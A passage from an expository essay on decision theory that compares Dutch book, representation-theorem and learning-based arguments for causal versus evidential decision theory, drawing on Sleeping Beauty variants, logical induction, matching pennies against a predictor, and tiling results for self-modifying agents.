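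On Sunday she could have calculated that always buying these tickets loses 0.5 × $24 − 0.5 × $18 = $3 on average. But when she is in the white room, she has ruled out the sequence black then grey, the only one in which a black-room ticket loses money. She therefore considers only the black rooms that come before or after a white one, where buying wins money.

Briggs's proof doesn't cover this case because Beauty's information differs between the rooms. She could avoid the loss by denying that her choice in one room is evidence about her choice in the other. Conitzer compares this to seeing Kim be kind to someone on her left and concluding nothing about how she treats people on her right. We can also suppose that a brain examination has shown that colour doesn't influence Beauty's decisions.

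The ticket looks worth buying to an evidential decision theorist as long as buying it in the white room raises her probability of buying it in the black room by more than one third, so the link between the rooms can be far from perfect. The tickle defence might still protect her if she knows her own decision-making so well that she learns nothing new from her act. She would then value the ticket at −$2 and refuse it, as a causal decision theorist does.

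Conitzer also gives a version without forgetting, replacing Beauty with twins who share a bank account and can't communicate. One wakes in the white room and the other in the black room, and they lose $2 between them. He grants that a joint loss is weaker evidence of irrationality than a loss by one person. But the usual examples of rational people doing badly together involve conflicting aims, and the twins both want the same thing. He also says the argument doesn't seem to apply when an act is evidence about a predictor's decision or a brain lesion, so it doesn't directly challenge one-boxing.

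### Can both arguments stand?

*A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (Korzukhin 2020) gives the remaining Dutch book, against causal thirders in a generalized version of Sleeping Beauty.

| | Causal decision theorist | Evidential decision theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer | Hitchcock | Conitzer |
| Thirder | Korzukhin | Briggs, Conitzer |

Korzukhin combines his Dutch book with Hitchcock's to argue against causal decision theory, since causal decision theorists lose money whether they are halfers or thirders. He also combines it with Briggs's to argue for halfing, since thirders lose under either decision theory. Conitzer's Dutch book weakens the argument for halfing, because halfers who follow evidential decision theory lose too.

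The Dutch books against the two theories are compatible because they use different scenarios, and one theory's loss in one scenario doesn't prevent the other's loss in another. If they are all sound, every combination of credence and theory is vulnerable in some problem of this kind, so avoiding Dutch books can't be what makes one of the theories right.

They give opposite explanations of the losses. Korzukhin blames causal decision theory for letting outcomes the agent knows are impossible influence the choice. A related puzzle, the absent-minded driver, shows how this can happen. A driver is on a road with two identical exits, and when he reaches one, he won't remember whether he has already passed the other. Leaving at the first is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2.

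If the driver is sure that he always takes the exit, he must be at the first one. He reasons causally that if he drove on, he would leave at the second exit and get 0, so he leaves now and gets 1. He gives up the 2 he would get by driving past both exits to avoid getting 0, which never happens to a driver who does the same thing at both exits.

Conitzer attributes the losses to evidential decision theorists counting the present act's effects again at other awakenings. This double counting doesn't cost evidential halfers money when the awakenings are indistinguishable, because their credences leave out the extra awakenings. In the coloured rooms, their credences are the same as everyone else's, so nothing offsets the double counting.

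Korzukhin's explanation seems to require a person's choices to match only when she can't tell the situations apart. Conitzer's Dutch book also requires a link between her choices in situations that she can tell apart but that don't differ in any relevant way. Someone could accept Korzukhin's case and resist Conitzer's by rejecting this wider link, though Kim's kindness makes it hard to reject.

Both arguments also count the losses from several awakenings against the person who made each bet. In *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz rejects this for causal halfers. He considers a version of Hitchcock's book with different prices, in which Beauty again loses $5. If she expects to buy the ticket at any other awakening, refusing it now would leave her with an expected loss of $15. Schwarz thinks Beauty is right to buy because she can't control both awakenings at once,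 and he compares her to a prisoner whose partner is a copy of herself. An evidential decision theorist in the white room can't use this defence. She buys the ticket because of what her choice indicates about the other room, so she can hardly say that only her present choice matters.

### When evidential decision theory is consistent

Demski's defence of evidential decision theory as dynamically consistent covers problems where payoffs depend on the acts an agent takes and not on its whole policy (what it would do in every circumstance). He pictures everything that could happen as a tree that branches at each observation and act. Let h be a point where the agent has to choose. If the choice affects only what happens after h, the value of a plan that includes doing a at h is:

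P(h) × E(U | h, a) + the contribution of branches that don't pass through h

Neither the second term nor P(h) depends on a, so the agent ranks the acts at h in the same order at the start as it does on reaching h.

Demski excludes the transparent version of Newcomb's problem and XOR Blackmail, in which whether a blackmailer sends a letter depends on how the victim would respond to it. He notes that causal decision theorists can also claim to be consistent if the test is whether they would want to change a later act while leaving the prediction alone. He finds this test less convincing because it leaves out causal decision theorists' wish to commit to one-boxing beforehand.

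Mary's bets don't meet Demski's condition. Her winnings depend only on her bet and the result of the game, but the probability of hearing each announcement, P(h), depends on her policy for responding to it. A gambler who always backs the Red Sox hears "you will lose" before 90% of games, and one who always backs the Yankees hears it before 10%. The baseball case is therefore like the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, and isn't a counterexample to Demski's argument.

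Sleeping Beauty's payoffs depend only on the tickets she buys, and nobody predicts her choices. In Hitchcock's version, an evidential halfer is consistent because, both on Sunday and when she wakes, she assigns a value of −$5 to buying the heads ticket at every awakening. An evidential thirder's valuation changes when she wakes because her credence in heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3, although she was certain to wake up whichever way the coin landed.

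The coloured rooms case meets Demski's condition as he states it, but evidential decision theorists are still inconsistent in it. Beauty has a 3/4 chance of seeing a white room at some point, and when she does, buying the ticket looks worth $4 to her, so the first term of the formula is $3. But if she buys tickets in white rooms, she probably also buys them in black ones. With probability 1/4, the rooms are black then grey, so she never sees a white room and buying costs her $24. The second term therefore falls by $6, and the total is −$3, as she calculated on Sunday. Demski's argument must also assume that a choice on one branch is not evidence about choices on other branches.

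## Whether a sure loss is the right kind of reason

Bookies can take money from followers of both theories, so a sure loss can't by itself show which theory is right. Philosophers were arguing about what such a loss shows long before anyone used a Dutch book against a decision theory, and many concluded that the money doesn't matter.

### Refusing to bet

The football fan with credences of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8 can avoid losing ten cents by turning the bookie down. A generous bookie might also make the same trades in the opposite direction, which would give the fan ten cents whatever the result. Hájek calls this a "Czech book". If a possible sure loss is a reason to obey the laws of probability, a possible sure gain looks like an equally good reason to break them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hájek avoids this result by assuming that people accept any bet that looks fair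 or better than fair. Under that assumption, people who obey the laws also accept the sure gains, and only people who break them accept sure losses.

A generous bookie could also leave the man in Damascus 2.5 ahead. The man values the Aleppo ticket at 2.5 before he chooses a city and at 0 while he is choosing. The bookie could therefore pay him 2.5 to write the ticket and then release him from it for nothing.

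A loss doesn't always reveal an unreasonable belief, either. Suppose someone has to price a $1 ticket on a mathematical statement and has no idea whether it is provable or refutable. A credence of one half seems reasonable, but a bookie who knows the answer can profit from any price between $0 and $1. The man in Damascus doesn't have this excuse, because his bookie knows nothing that he doesn't.

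### One ticket with two prices

A common answer to these doubts is that a Dutch book only illustrates a fault that exists whether or not anyone bets. Brian Skyrms found this view in Ramsey, who wrote that the choices of someone with inconsistent credences "would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him". The fan's two single-team tickets together pay the same as the combined ticket, but even without betting, the fan values the pair at $0.70 and the combined ticket at $0.80. Armendt calls valuing the same thing in two ways "divided-mind" inconsistency.

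David Christensen tried to locate the fault in the beliefs alone by saying that they "sanction" certain bets as fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that beliefs sanction bets only in combination with preferences. This objection is a problem for a theory of belief, but it hardly matters for a decision theory, which is a rule for combining beliefs with preferences.

Demski's Dutch book seems to fit this reading, since the man puts two different prices on the same ticket. A causal decision theorist can reply, as before, that only the first price is a forecast.

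This reply is weaker because both prices come from the man's own theory. He doesn't need evidential decision theory to reach the first price. Buying the ticket affects neither his journey nor the appointment book, so the causal formula also gives him a 0.5 chance of going to Aleppo and dying there, which makes the ticket worth 2.5.

### Bets made at two times

People often change their prices for good reasons, so giving different prices for the same bet at different times is less suspicious than giving them at once. Christensen argued that diachronic Dutch books therefore don't reveal inconsistency. He imagined someone who has taken a drug that will soon convince them they can fly. They would be foolish to trust that future belief now, but distrusting it exposes them to a Dutch book of van Fraassen's kind. However, Christensen's argument would also apply to people who plan to violate conditionalization,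 and many philosophers want to keep the Dutch book argument against them.

*Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* (Mahtani 2015) offers a test that separates the two cases. A set of sentences is logically inconsistent if no interpretation of their non-logical words makes them all true. By analogy, Mahtani counts an agent as incoherent if it would accept bets that lose money under every such interpretation. In her example, Alan has a credence of 0.6 that all whales are mammals and 0.5 that not all whales are mammals. He pays £1.10 in total for a £1 bet on each sentence and gets back exactly £1. He would lose the same ten pence if "whales" meant fish.

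Delia has a credence of 0.7 that kebabs are healthy. She thinks there is a 20% chance that drink will raise this to 0.9 by 10pm, and she doesn't trust that later opinion. The bookie offers her three deals:

| Deal | When it applies | Terms for Delia |
|---|---|---|
| Early evening | always | pays £0.04, gets £0.20 if her credence at 10pm is 0.9 |
| Early evening | only if her credence at 10pm is 0.9 | gets £0.70, pays £1 if kebabs are healthy |
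| 10pm | only if the bookie sees that her credence is 0.9 | pays £0.90, gets £1 if kebabs are healthy |

Delia loses four pence whatever happens, but this depends on what the sentence "Delia's credence is 0.9" means. If it meant something false, the bookie could still see that her credence was 0.9 and sell her the last ticket, but the second deal would lapse and the first would pay nothing. She would then come out six pence ahead if "kebabs are healthy" were true. Mahtani concludes that Delia isn't incoherent.

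Fred, a science student, plans to become 90% confident in a hypothesis if an experiment gives a result that he currently thinks would justify only 70% confidence. The bookie offers him the same deals, with the experimental result in place of the 10pm credence, and Fred loses four pence under every interpretation. The bookie must know Fred's plan in advance. Mahtani leaves open whether coherence depends on such plans, partly because people who forget things violate conditionalization without seeming incoherent.

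By this test, Demski's book resembles Fred's. The man in Damascus pays 2 for a ticket and sells the same ticket for 1, so he loses 1 whatever the words on it mean. The bookie must know in advance how the man will value the ticket while choosing, but this only requires knowing the man's decision theory, and a defender of that theory can hardly complain that the bookie relies on it.

Psycho Insurance gives a less clear result. The player's second bet pays if "the prediction was right", so her loss depends on "she pressed the button" being true when she has pressed it. If that sentence meant something false, she could make a profit. But once the bookie has seen her press, he can offer the same payments on "the predictor expected her to press", and she loses $0.50 under every interpretation. Such a small change of wording shouldn't decide whether she is rational. In a related complaint, Joel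 Pust says that Mahtani's account of logical form is too narrow and that a better one would also count Delia's loss.

Rachael Briggs, who devised the Dutch book against evidential thirders, distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt, in which an agent suspects itself of incoherence. The box buyer who pays $0.20 to cancel Tuesday's sale looks like a self-doubter, but on Monday he already holds the theory that will lead him to buy a box on Tuesday, whereas the person who took the drug can blame the drug.

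The two-prices reading can therefore cover bets made at different times, provided that the agent learns nothing in between and can foresee its own change of price. But this reading doesn't favour either theory. Mary, the baseball gambler, can also foresee that the announcement will change how much she values a Yankees bet, although her defenders can at least say that she hears it between bets.

### Kosoy's objection

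Vanessa Kosoy, who studies the mathematics of learning agents, raised a more basic objection in the comments on Demski's 2021 post *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*. Demski had praised logical induction for defining rational belief by which traders can't exploit it, without prescribing how an agent must revise its beliefs. Kosoy asked why exploitability should matter "if making such trades is not actually possible" given the agent's environment and goals. In her view, beliefs serve action, so the standards for good beliefs should come from what helps an agent get what it wants.

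They were discussing how beliefs should change, but the objection applies equally to the ticket on Aleppo, since nobody in the original story sells such tickets. The objection is weaker against Oesterheld and Conitzer's box offer, because there the seller is part of the buyer's environment and the losing trade is the decision problem itself.

Demski replied that the objection made sense to him and was a weakness of the idea. He defended Dutch books on the grounds that they lead to principles that seem attractive for other reasons. He added that he would welcome a formal link to more practical standards, and that he might be able to defend his position without Dutch books.

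Some of the principles that Dutch book arguments support are unattractive. The arguments support the laws of probability, but van Fraassen's version would also require Delia to defer to her opinions when drunk. A version with infinitely many bets supports countable additivity, which de Finetti himself rejected. This principle rules out thinking that every whole number is equally likely to be picked.

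Vann McGee devised an infinite series of bets that each have a positive expected value but together guarantee a loss. The series works against expected utility maximizers whose utilities have no upper or lower limit and who leave infinitely many possibilities open, so both causal and evidential decision theorists can be vulnerable to it.

Someone who accepts the attractive conclusions and rejects the others is relying on those "other reasons". A Dutch book can still show where to look for a fault.

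### Two representation theorems

Spencer's *An argument against causal decision theory* describes the debate over particular cases as an impasse, because most causal decision theorists distrust the intuitions that count against their theory. One could try to avoid relying on either intuitions or Dutch books by asking which theory fits coherent preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls such coherence a minimal account of rationality, which sets aside whether the agent's beliefs and desires are reasonable.

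The usual tool is a representation theorem. According to *Decision Theory*, an article on Encyclopedia.com, the theorist lists rules for preferences, argues that rationality requires them, and proves that anyone who follows them ranks options as if by expected utility, for some set of probabilities and utilities.

Evidential decision theorists use a theorem that the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved in the 1960s and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey adopted. It assumes that the agent can rank all propositions, including propositions about its own acts, by how welcome the news of their truth would be. The ranking must be consistent and free of sudden jumps. If A and B can't both be true, "A or B" must rank between them. A further rule ensures that comparisons between such mixtures reveal a stable pattern of probabilities. The theorem also assumes that the agent can always divide a possibility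 into more detailed ones. It then guarantees that there are probabilities P and values V such that, for incompatible A and B:

V(A or B) = [P(A) × V(A) + P(B) × V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

This is the rule for averaging conditional expectations, and it doesn't mention causes.

The theorem doesn't usually determine the probabilities uniquely. In *Representation theorems and the indeterminacy of mental content*, Schwarz points out that preferences of this kind fix at most the product of a proposition's probability and its value. Suppose two gardeners both assign a value of 0 to no news. One gives rain a probability of 0.5 and values rain at +1 and dry weather at −1. The other gives rain a probability of 0.75 and values rain at +1 and dry weather at −3. With matching adjustments to their other beliefs and values, the gardeners rank every proposition in the same order. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision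 Theory* mentions that the probabilities become unique if we assume unbounded utilities or add the agent's judgements about which propositions are more likely.

Causal decision theory had no comparable theorem until James Joyce proved one in the 1990s. In his theorem, an agent makes two rankings under various suppositions, one of preference and one of likelihood. Each ranking must follow rules like Bolker's, and the two must fit together. If these conditions hold, the agent ranks options by expected utility under each supposition, with unique probabilities and with utilities that are unique once we choose a zero and a unit.

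The theorem can give either decision theory, depending on how the agent supposes an act. If the man in Damascus supposes that he is in fact going to Aleppo, he expects to die, and the theorem gives evidential decision theory. If he instead considers what would happen if he went there, holding the book's entry fixed, he gives himself an even chance of dying, and the theorem gives causal decision theory. Joyce thus removed an apparent advantage of evidential decision theory without creating one for causal decision theory. The axioms allow either kind of supposition and don't require the two to agree, whereas Demski's argument does.

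Bradley (2006) took a similar approach in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, proving a theorem about preferences over both facts and conditional possibilities. The frameworks of Ramsey, Jeffrey and the statistician Leonard Savage are special cases of it. A theorem that covers more theories is useful for comparing them, but it can give less help in choosing between them.

In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue that representation theorems can't justify maximizing expected utility at all. One difficulty is that a theorem can show that someone's preferences match certain probabilities and values without showing that the person holds those probabilities as beliefs, or that they are good beliefs to act on.

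### Trust through correction

An agent can also judge its expectations by what happens when it acts. If it predicts what an act would lead to and then takes that act, it finds out whether it was right, though it never sees the results of acts it doesn't take. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski says that a counterfactual hypothesis "sticks its neck out", meaning that it can turn out to be wrong when the agent takes the act.

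Demski (2018) had already suggested the idea as a standard for learning agents in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*. Such an agent's counterfactual expectations should not keep going wrong in a pattern that it could find and remove. On this view, we come to trust counterfactual expectations as we do weather forecasts, when they hold up against what happens.

Suppose the box buyer faces the same seller 800 times. He buys B1 in 400 rounds and B2 in the other 400, and he can't tell beforehand which he will pick. The seller is right 75% of the time, as before, and her errors are split evenly between predicting the other box and predicting no purchase. Under the causal formula, each box he buys is worth about $0.69 more than its price, so he expects to gain $550 in total. But only 200 of his boxes contain the $3, and he loses $200. This shows the formula's error without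 a side bet or a guaranteed loss, since any single purchase might have paid off.

A causal decision theorist can answer with the same figures:

| | He buys B1 | He buys B2 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Rounds in which B1 contains $3 | 100 | 350 | 450 |

B1 contains the money in 450 of the 800 rounds, or 56.25%, which is the probability the buyer used. His estimate was right about B1 in general and wrong only for the rounds in which he bought it. On the causal view, those rounds are a biased sample, just as business-class passengers are richer than passengers in general. If the seller opened the other box after each purchase, the buyer would usually see $3 in it and conclude that he should have bought that one.

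To replace the betting argument, the learning argument therefore has to explain why an expectation about an act should match the rounds in which the agent performs it. One reason is practical. Those are the rounds that determine how much money he ends up with, and a buyer who corrected his estimate to match them would refuse the boxes and save $200. This also answers Kosoy's objection, because the standard comes from results in the agent's own environment. (Her own theory, infra-Bayesianism, likewise judges agents by guarantees about the rewards they will get.)

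The argument also has to show that the agent would collect the evidence it needs. An agent may never try an act that looks bad, and trying everything would be disastrous if one option were a button that destroys the world. Demski therefore expects any proof that agents learn correct counterfactuals to assume that there are no such traps and that the agent gets enough feedback about how well it is doing. Even then, the proof would cover only the long run. Someone who faces Newcomb's problem once has no record to learn from. Demski's Dutch book argument doesn't depend on such a record, because the bookie needs the agent to make only one choice.

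### One fault or two?

Both arguments seem to reveal the same fault in the box buyer. His counterfactual expectation for a purchase is about $0.94 higher than his conditional one. A bookie could exploit this gap, and the buyer's average error over 800 rounds is the same size.

Demski's work suggests a common source too. In 2018 he already thought that counterfactual expectations with correctable errors were faulty, and he noted that an agent might make side bets against them. He didn't count this as a Dutch book at the time, but later added a note that one was possible. He also acknowledged that neither argument applies to acts the agent never takes.

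But the two arguments give different results for evidential decision theorists. In the coloured rooms, a long record of white rooms would confirm Beauty's expectation of gaining $4, although she loses $2 in every run of the experiment. When there is both a white and a black room, her records for the two colours both include the same $18 of winnings. Mary's expectations are also accurate. When she hears that she will lose and backs the Red Sox, she expects to lose $1, and she always does.

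So the learning argument reveals a fault in the box buyer's expectations but not in Beauty's or Mary's. This may be because Beauty and Mary lose money for another reason, such as double counting or the way evidential decision theory handles new information.

A causal decision theorist will suspect that the test is biased. If an agent's probabilities are accurate, its conditional expectation for an act equals the average result when it performs that act, so evidential decision theory is bound to pass. Schwarz made a similar complaint about Ahmed's way of averaging gamblers' winnings. Defenders of the learning argument need a reason for the comparison that doesn't already assume evidential decision theory. The most promising one is that an agent can only observe the results of what it actually does.

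## Matching pennies against an opponent who sees the move

Experience can correct an agent's expectations about its acts only if there is a standard for which errors the agent should have avoided, because some errors are too hard to foresee. Demski took his standard from logical induction, which applies a similar test to ordinary beliefs.

### Beliefs as market prices

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) asked how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it hasn't had time to prove or refute. Like de Finetti, they treat each probability as the price at which the reasoner will buy or sell a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. Proofs arrive slowly, and the reasoner revises the prices every day.

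A trader is a program that reads the history of these prices and decides what to buy and sell. Its running time may grow only polynomially with the number of days. Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5, and it gains 50 cents a day from then on. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not, counting every outcome that the proofs so far leave open. Prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no trader exploits them.

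This criterion is weaker than forbidding Dutch books. The reasoner may lose money now and then, or lose to a trader that needs too much computing time, but it can't keep losing to an efficient trader. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable method can meet the criterion, though the method is far too slow to use and most of its guarantees concern the long run.

Under the criterion, if the digits of π are too hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" must approach 10 cents for large n, because a trader could profit from any other stable price. The criterion also covers statements about the prices themselves, such as a sentence that is true exactly if its own price is below 50 cents. Traders would want to buy this sentence at 40 cents and sell it at 60. Garrabrant and colleagues require each trader's orders to change gradually as prices change, so the orders balance at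 some price in between. If the reasoner faces a new sentence of this kind every day, the prices approach 50 cents.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Demski began with the rule that supposing something true should lead to what is true, which he thought any account of counterfactuals should satisfy. For example, supposing that 2 + 2 = 4 should give ordinary mathematics, even though nobody knows quite what mathematics would be like if 2 + 2 were 3. Likewise, if an agent fully understands its situation and supposes that it performs the act it will in fact perform, it should correctly predict what will happen.

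An agent that is still learning can't meet this standard, since it doesn't yet know what will happen. Requiring it only to choose well on average over the situations it initially considered possible would guarantee nothing about its actual situation, and a logical inductor has no fixed set of initial probabilities to average over. Demski proposed instead that an agent should not be able to correct its counterfactuals systematically. As with prices, errors are allowed, but no efficient method should be able to find and remove a pattern in them. If the agent keeps meeting similar situations, its predictions for the acts it takes must not keep differing from the results.

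The principle doesn't require the agent to try dangerous acts. *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 1)* gives the example of opening red doors that may hide monsters that could destroy the universe. An agent that leaves the doors shut has made no prediction that experience could correct.

### Heads, tails and a safe quarter

In Demski's game of matching pennies, the agent picks heads or tails each round, and an opponent who sees the move responds so that the agent gets 0. The agent would have got 1 by picking the other side. Demski uses a framework from Eisenstat in which the payoff is a function of the agent's act, so after each round the agent can recalculate the payoff using the other act.

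Let p be the agent's probability that it will pick heads. Heads would pay 1 only in the rounds where the agent picks tails, so its expectations are:

E(U | do(heads)) = 1 − p

E(U | do(tails)) = p

E(U | heads) = E(U | tails) = 0

A causal agent picks heads if p is below one half and tails if p is above it. Ties aside, "I will pick heads" is therefore true exactly when its price is below 50 cents. As with the self-undermining sentence, the price settles at one half. The agent's choices come to look random, and it expects 1/2 from either side but gets 0 every time.

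Suppose the agent has a third option, declining to play, which always pays 1/4. The causal agent keeps playing because it expects 1/2 from each round. After 1,000 rounds it has nothing, though it expected about 500, while an agent that always declined has 250. Demski writes that the evidential agent "will keep going after the illusory 1/2 expected utility", but he must mean the causal agent, because he has just explained that an evidential agent expects 0 from each side and so would take the 1/4.

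Giving the causal agent some probability of declining doesn't help, for the same arithmetic reason as with the box buyer. If the environment penalizes only the side the agent picks, the two sides' counterfactual expectations add up to at least 1, so one of them is always at least 1/2.

The causal agent's prices can satisfy the logical induction criterion throughout. Heads would have paid 1 in about half the rounds, and no efficient trader can tell beforehand which ones, so 50 cents is a fair price for "heads would pay 1". The error appears only in the rounds where the agent picks heads. Demski's principle is stricter than the criterion it is modeled on, because it tests predictions about an act only against the rounds where the agent takes that act. The causal agent has the information it needs, since it also believes that its expected payoff given heads is 0, but it doesn't use that belief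 to choose.

### An unfair game or bad counterfactuals

Eisenstat called environments like this one unfair because the payoff of each act depends on which act the agent actually takes, in a way that makes it impossible to do well. On this view, a poor result is no criticism of the agent. Demski instead blames the agent's counterfactuals. If the opponent can see the move, the agent will get 0 whichever side it picks, so an agent that expects 1/2 has misunderstood the game.

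If the opponent actually sees the move, Demski is right by causal standards too. The agent's move causes the opponent's response, so an ordinary causal decision theorist would expect 0 from either side of the penny and decline to play. The figure of 1/2 comes from holding the response fixed while changing the move, which makes causal sense only if the opponent responded to a prediction. Alex Appel describes this version of the game, with a powerful predictor as the opponent, in *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*. The disagreement there is the familiar one about Newcomb's problem.

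In Part 1 of the argument, Demski gives a reason to treat even the prediction as something the agent controls. An agent that learns about its situation by trying different acts will find that whatever influences its choice looks like a result of that choice. In this game, the agent would see the opponent's response follow its own move every time. A causal decision theorist can answer that an experiment reveals causes only if nothing else is linked to the experimenter's choices. For example, a drug trial proves little if the doctors judging the patients' health know who gets the drug. But the agent in this game has no way to run an experiment without such a link, and more rounds would give it the same results.

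The safe option also weakens Eisenstat's diagnosis. No agent can win by choosing heads or tails, but any agent can decline and collect 1/4. The complaint of unfairness is stronger if the environment contains a fixed simulation of one program and penalizes whatever that program would pick, because another program could then make the same move and be paid for it. Appel counts this second case as unfair even though the payoffs depend only on moves.

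### Scoring only the act taken

Benson-Tilsen, in *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, describes a way to build the stricter test into the market. (Garrabrant inductor is another name for a logical inductor.) Each day the scheme works as follows:

1. For every act the agent might take, the traders receive that act as an input and place their orders. This gives a separate set of prices for each act.
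2. The agent calculates the expected utility of each act from that act's own prices and takes the best one.
3. Only the prices for the act it took go into the permanent record, and the scheme judges traders by what they predicted given that act.

In matching pennies, a trader that values heads or tails at 1/2 loses money whenever the agent picks that side, and traders that predict 0 gain at its expense. The prices of both sides should therefore fall until declining looks better, provided that the market values declining at about 1/4. The agent then stops playing. Its last predictions about heads and tails are roughly right because it learned them by losing many rounds.

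Suppose instead that the market starts out valuing declining at 0. The agent has no reason to prefer declining, so it may never decline, and then no trader loses anything by undervaluing it. A trader could also gain influence by accurately predicting the agent's usual act, then use that influence to support absurd predictions about the other acts. Benson-Tilsen admits that the scheme "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals" and presents it as a baseline. Demski's principle has the same limitation.

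### The collapse lemma

Demski noticed that philosophers already had an argument along similar lines. Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, draws attention to a result in Gibbard and Harper's original paper on causal decision theory. Write a > s for "if the agent were to do a, s would result". The lemma concerns three probabilities:

| Probability | Meaning | Winning with heads, when p = 1/2 |
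|---|---|---|
| P(s \| a) | s, given that the agent does a | 0 |
| P(a > s) | s would result if the agent did a | 1/2 |
| P(a > s \| a) | the same counterfactual, given that the agent does a | 0 |

Gibbard and Harper assume that if the agent in fact does a, then "s would result if it did a" is true exactly when s is true. This is Demski's rule about supposing what is true, applied to acts. It follows that:

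P(a > s | a) = P((a > s) and a) / P(a) = P(s and a) / P(a) = P(s | a)

So once an agent learns what it has done and conditionalizes, its probability for the counterfactual becomes the ordinary conditional probability. The lemma doesn't imply that the agent should use this later probability when choosing. That conclusion requires a further argument, such as Andy Egan's from 2007.

Egan imagined a woman deciding whether to shoot her rival. She wants to shoot only if she will hit him. A brain lesion makes people murderous and ruins their aim. She doubts she will shoot, so she doubts she has the lesion. She may therefore be 90% confident that she would hit him if she fired. But given that she fires, she probably has the lesion, and her confidence might drop to 20%. Egan thought she shouldn't shoot, and that agents should evaluate acts by the causal beliefs they will hold after acting, since those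 beliefs are better informed.

Egan also thought that causal decision theory was right about Newcomb's problem. The lemma makes that view hard to reconcile with his rule, because the rule gives the same values as evidential decision theory and so recommends one-boxing. One could avoid this result by rejecting the assumption behind the lemma. But switching to Lewis's version of causal decision theory, which considers only the chances an act would produce, isn't enough, because Fusco shows that the rule still gives the same values as evidential decision theory there.

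Fusco thinks causal decision theorists still need to answer Egan, and she suggests they question conditionalization. If someone was certain it wouldn't rain and then accepts that it might, they should give rain some probability, but conditionalizing can never raise a probability from zero. Fusco proposes that counterfactuals about chances also need a special rule. If an agent is sure that an act would produce certain chances, it should adopt those chances as its probabilities after acting. If it is unsure which chances the act would produce, it should average the possible chances, weighted by the probabilities it gave them before acting.

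In matching pennies against a predictor, this rule has an odd result. Before choosing, the agent thinks it equally likely that heads would certainly win and that heads would certainly lose. After picking heads, it should therefore give itself an even chance of having won, however many rounds it has lost. The rule makes the two expectations agree by changing the accurate one. It also exposes the agent to the bookie who sold barometer tickets, since the agent now plans to violate conditionalization. Fusco presents her proposal as only a start, and a defender could restrict the rule to agents who don't face predictors, but causal decision theorists need it for agents who do.

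### Agents that don't want to replace themselves

Demski thought the best support for his principle might come from research on "tiling" theorems. An agent that can rewrite its own program might decide to become a different kind of agent. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute look for conditions under which it would have no reason to do so. They call these results "tiling" theorems because the same design repeats over time, like tiles on a floor.

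Eisenstat proved a result of this kind for logical inductors, which Appel wrote up. It assumes that the agent's expected utility for "whatever I choose" equals its expected utility for the specific act it then chooses. For a single choice, the reasoning is short:

E(U | own choice) = E(U | do(act it picks)) ≥ E(U | do(rival's act))

The equality holds by assumption, and the inequality holds because the agent picks the act with the highest expectation. So the agent never expects to gain by handing the choice to a rival program whose acts it can work out in advance. Eisenstat's theorem extends this, in the long run, to any fixed number of consecutive choices.

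In matching pennies, the causal agent expects 0 from "whatever I choose" and 1/2 from heads, so the equality fails. The agent would like to hand its choice to a program that always plays heads, but that program would also get 0 if the opponent responds to whatever move is made.

Demski lists three ways the assumption could hold. First, the agent might learn to predict its own act, but some situations prevent this, such as an offer that pays $100 minus an amount that grows with the probability the agent gave to the act it takes. Second, its counterfactual and conditional expectations might agree for every act it might take. If the agent is still unsure what it will do, those acts must then look about equally good, since otherwise it could predict its choice. Each act is therefore worth about as much as "whatever I choose". Third, the expectations might differ in ways that happen to cancel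 out, which Demski finds odd but can't rule out. Agreement between the two expectations is therefore sufficient for Eisenstat's assumption but not necessary.

Even then, the agent may have other reasons to rewrite itself. In counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, the expected value of being an agent that pays is 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, an agent following either causal or evidential decision theory would keep the $10, so it would want to change itself before the toss. The problem satisfies all of Eisenstat's assumptions, but his theorem compares only sequences of acts and doesn't cover what an agent would have done if the coin had landed differently.

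Appel's own result addresses self-replacement directly by having the agent choose both an act and the program that will make the next choice. The result again assumes that "whatever I choose" is worth the same as the specific choice, and Appel notes that causal decision theory "spectacularly fails" this in matching pennies. An agent using conditional expectations satisfies it, because it values heads, tails and whatever it picks at 0 each. But the result also requires a fair environment, where learning that this agent chose an act is not bad news about the act. A predictor that penalizes only this agent's choices violates that assumption. Eisenstat's complaint therefore remains relevant even after the counterfactuals are corrected, because an agent with accurate expectations could still gain by becoming a program that the predictor isn't simulating.

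The proof has other weaknesses. It needs exact equalities, which logical inductors reach only in the limit. The argument fails if the agent explores, but without exploration the conditional expectations may be undefined. The proof also relies on an assumption about trusting one's future beliefs, and Appel became less confident in it after a reader objected.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, prove related results for updateless decision theory, under which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning anything. Such an agent pays the $10 in counterfactual mugging. Their main theorem still needs an assumption about fairness, and it allows each rewrite to change only one of the agent's responses. In place of Appel's equality, it assumes that the agent expects at least as much from "whatever my calculation selects" as from the best specific option.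 The causal agent in matching pennies would fail this too, since it expects 0 from the former and 1/2 from the latter. They consider the assumption rather strong even for agents that satisfy it, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

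## Repeated Newcomb problems in a market of predictions

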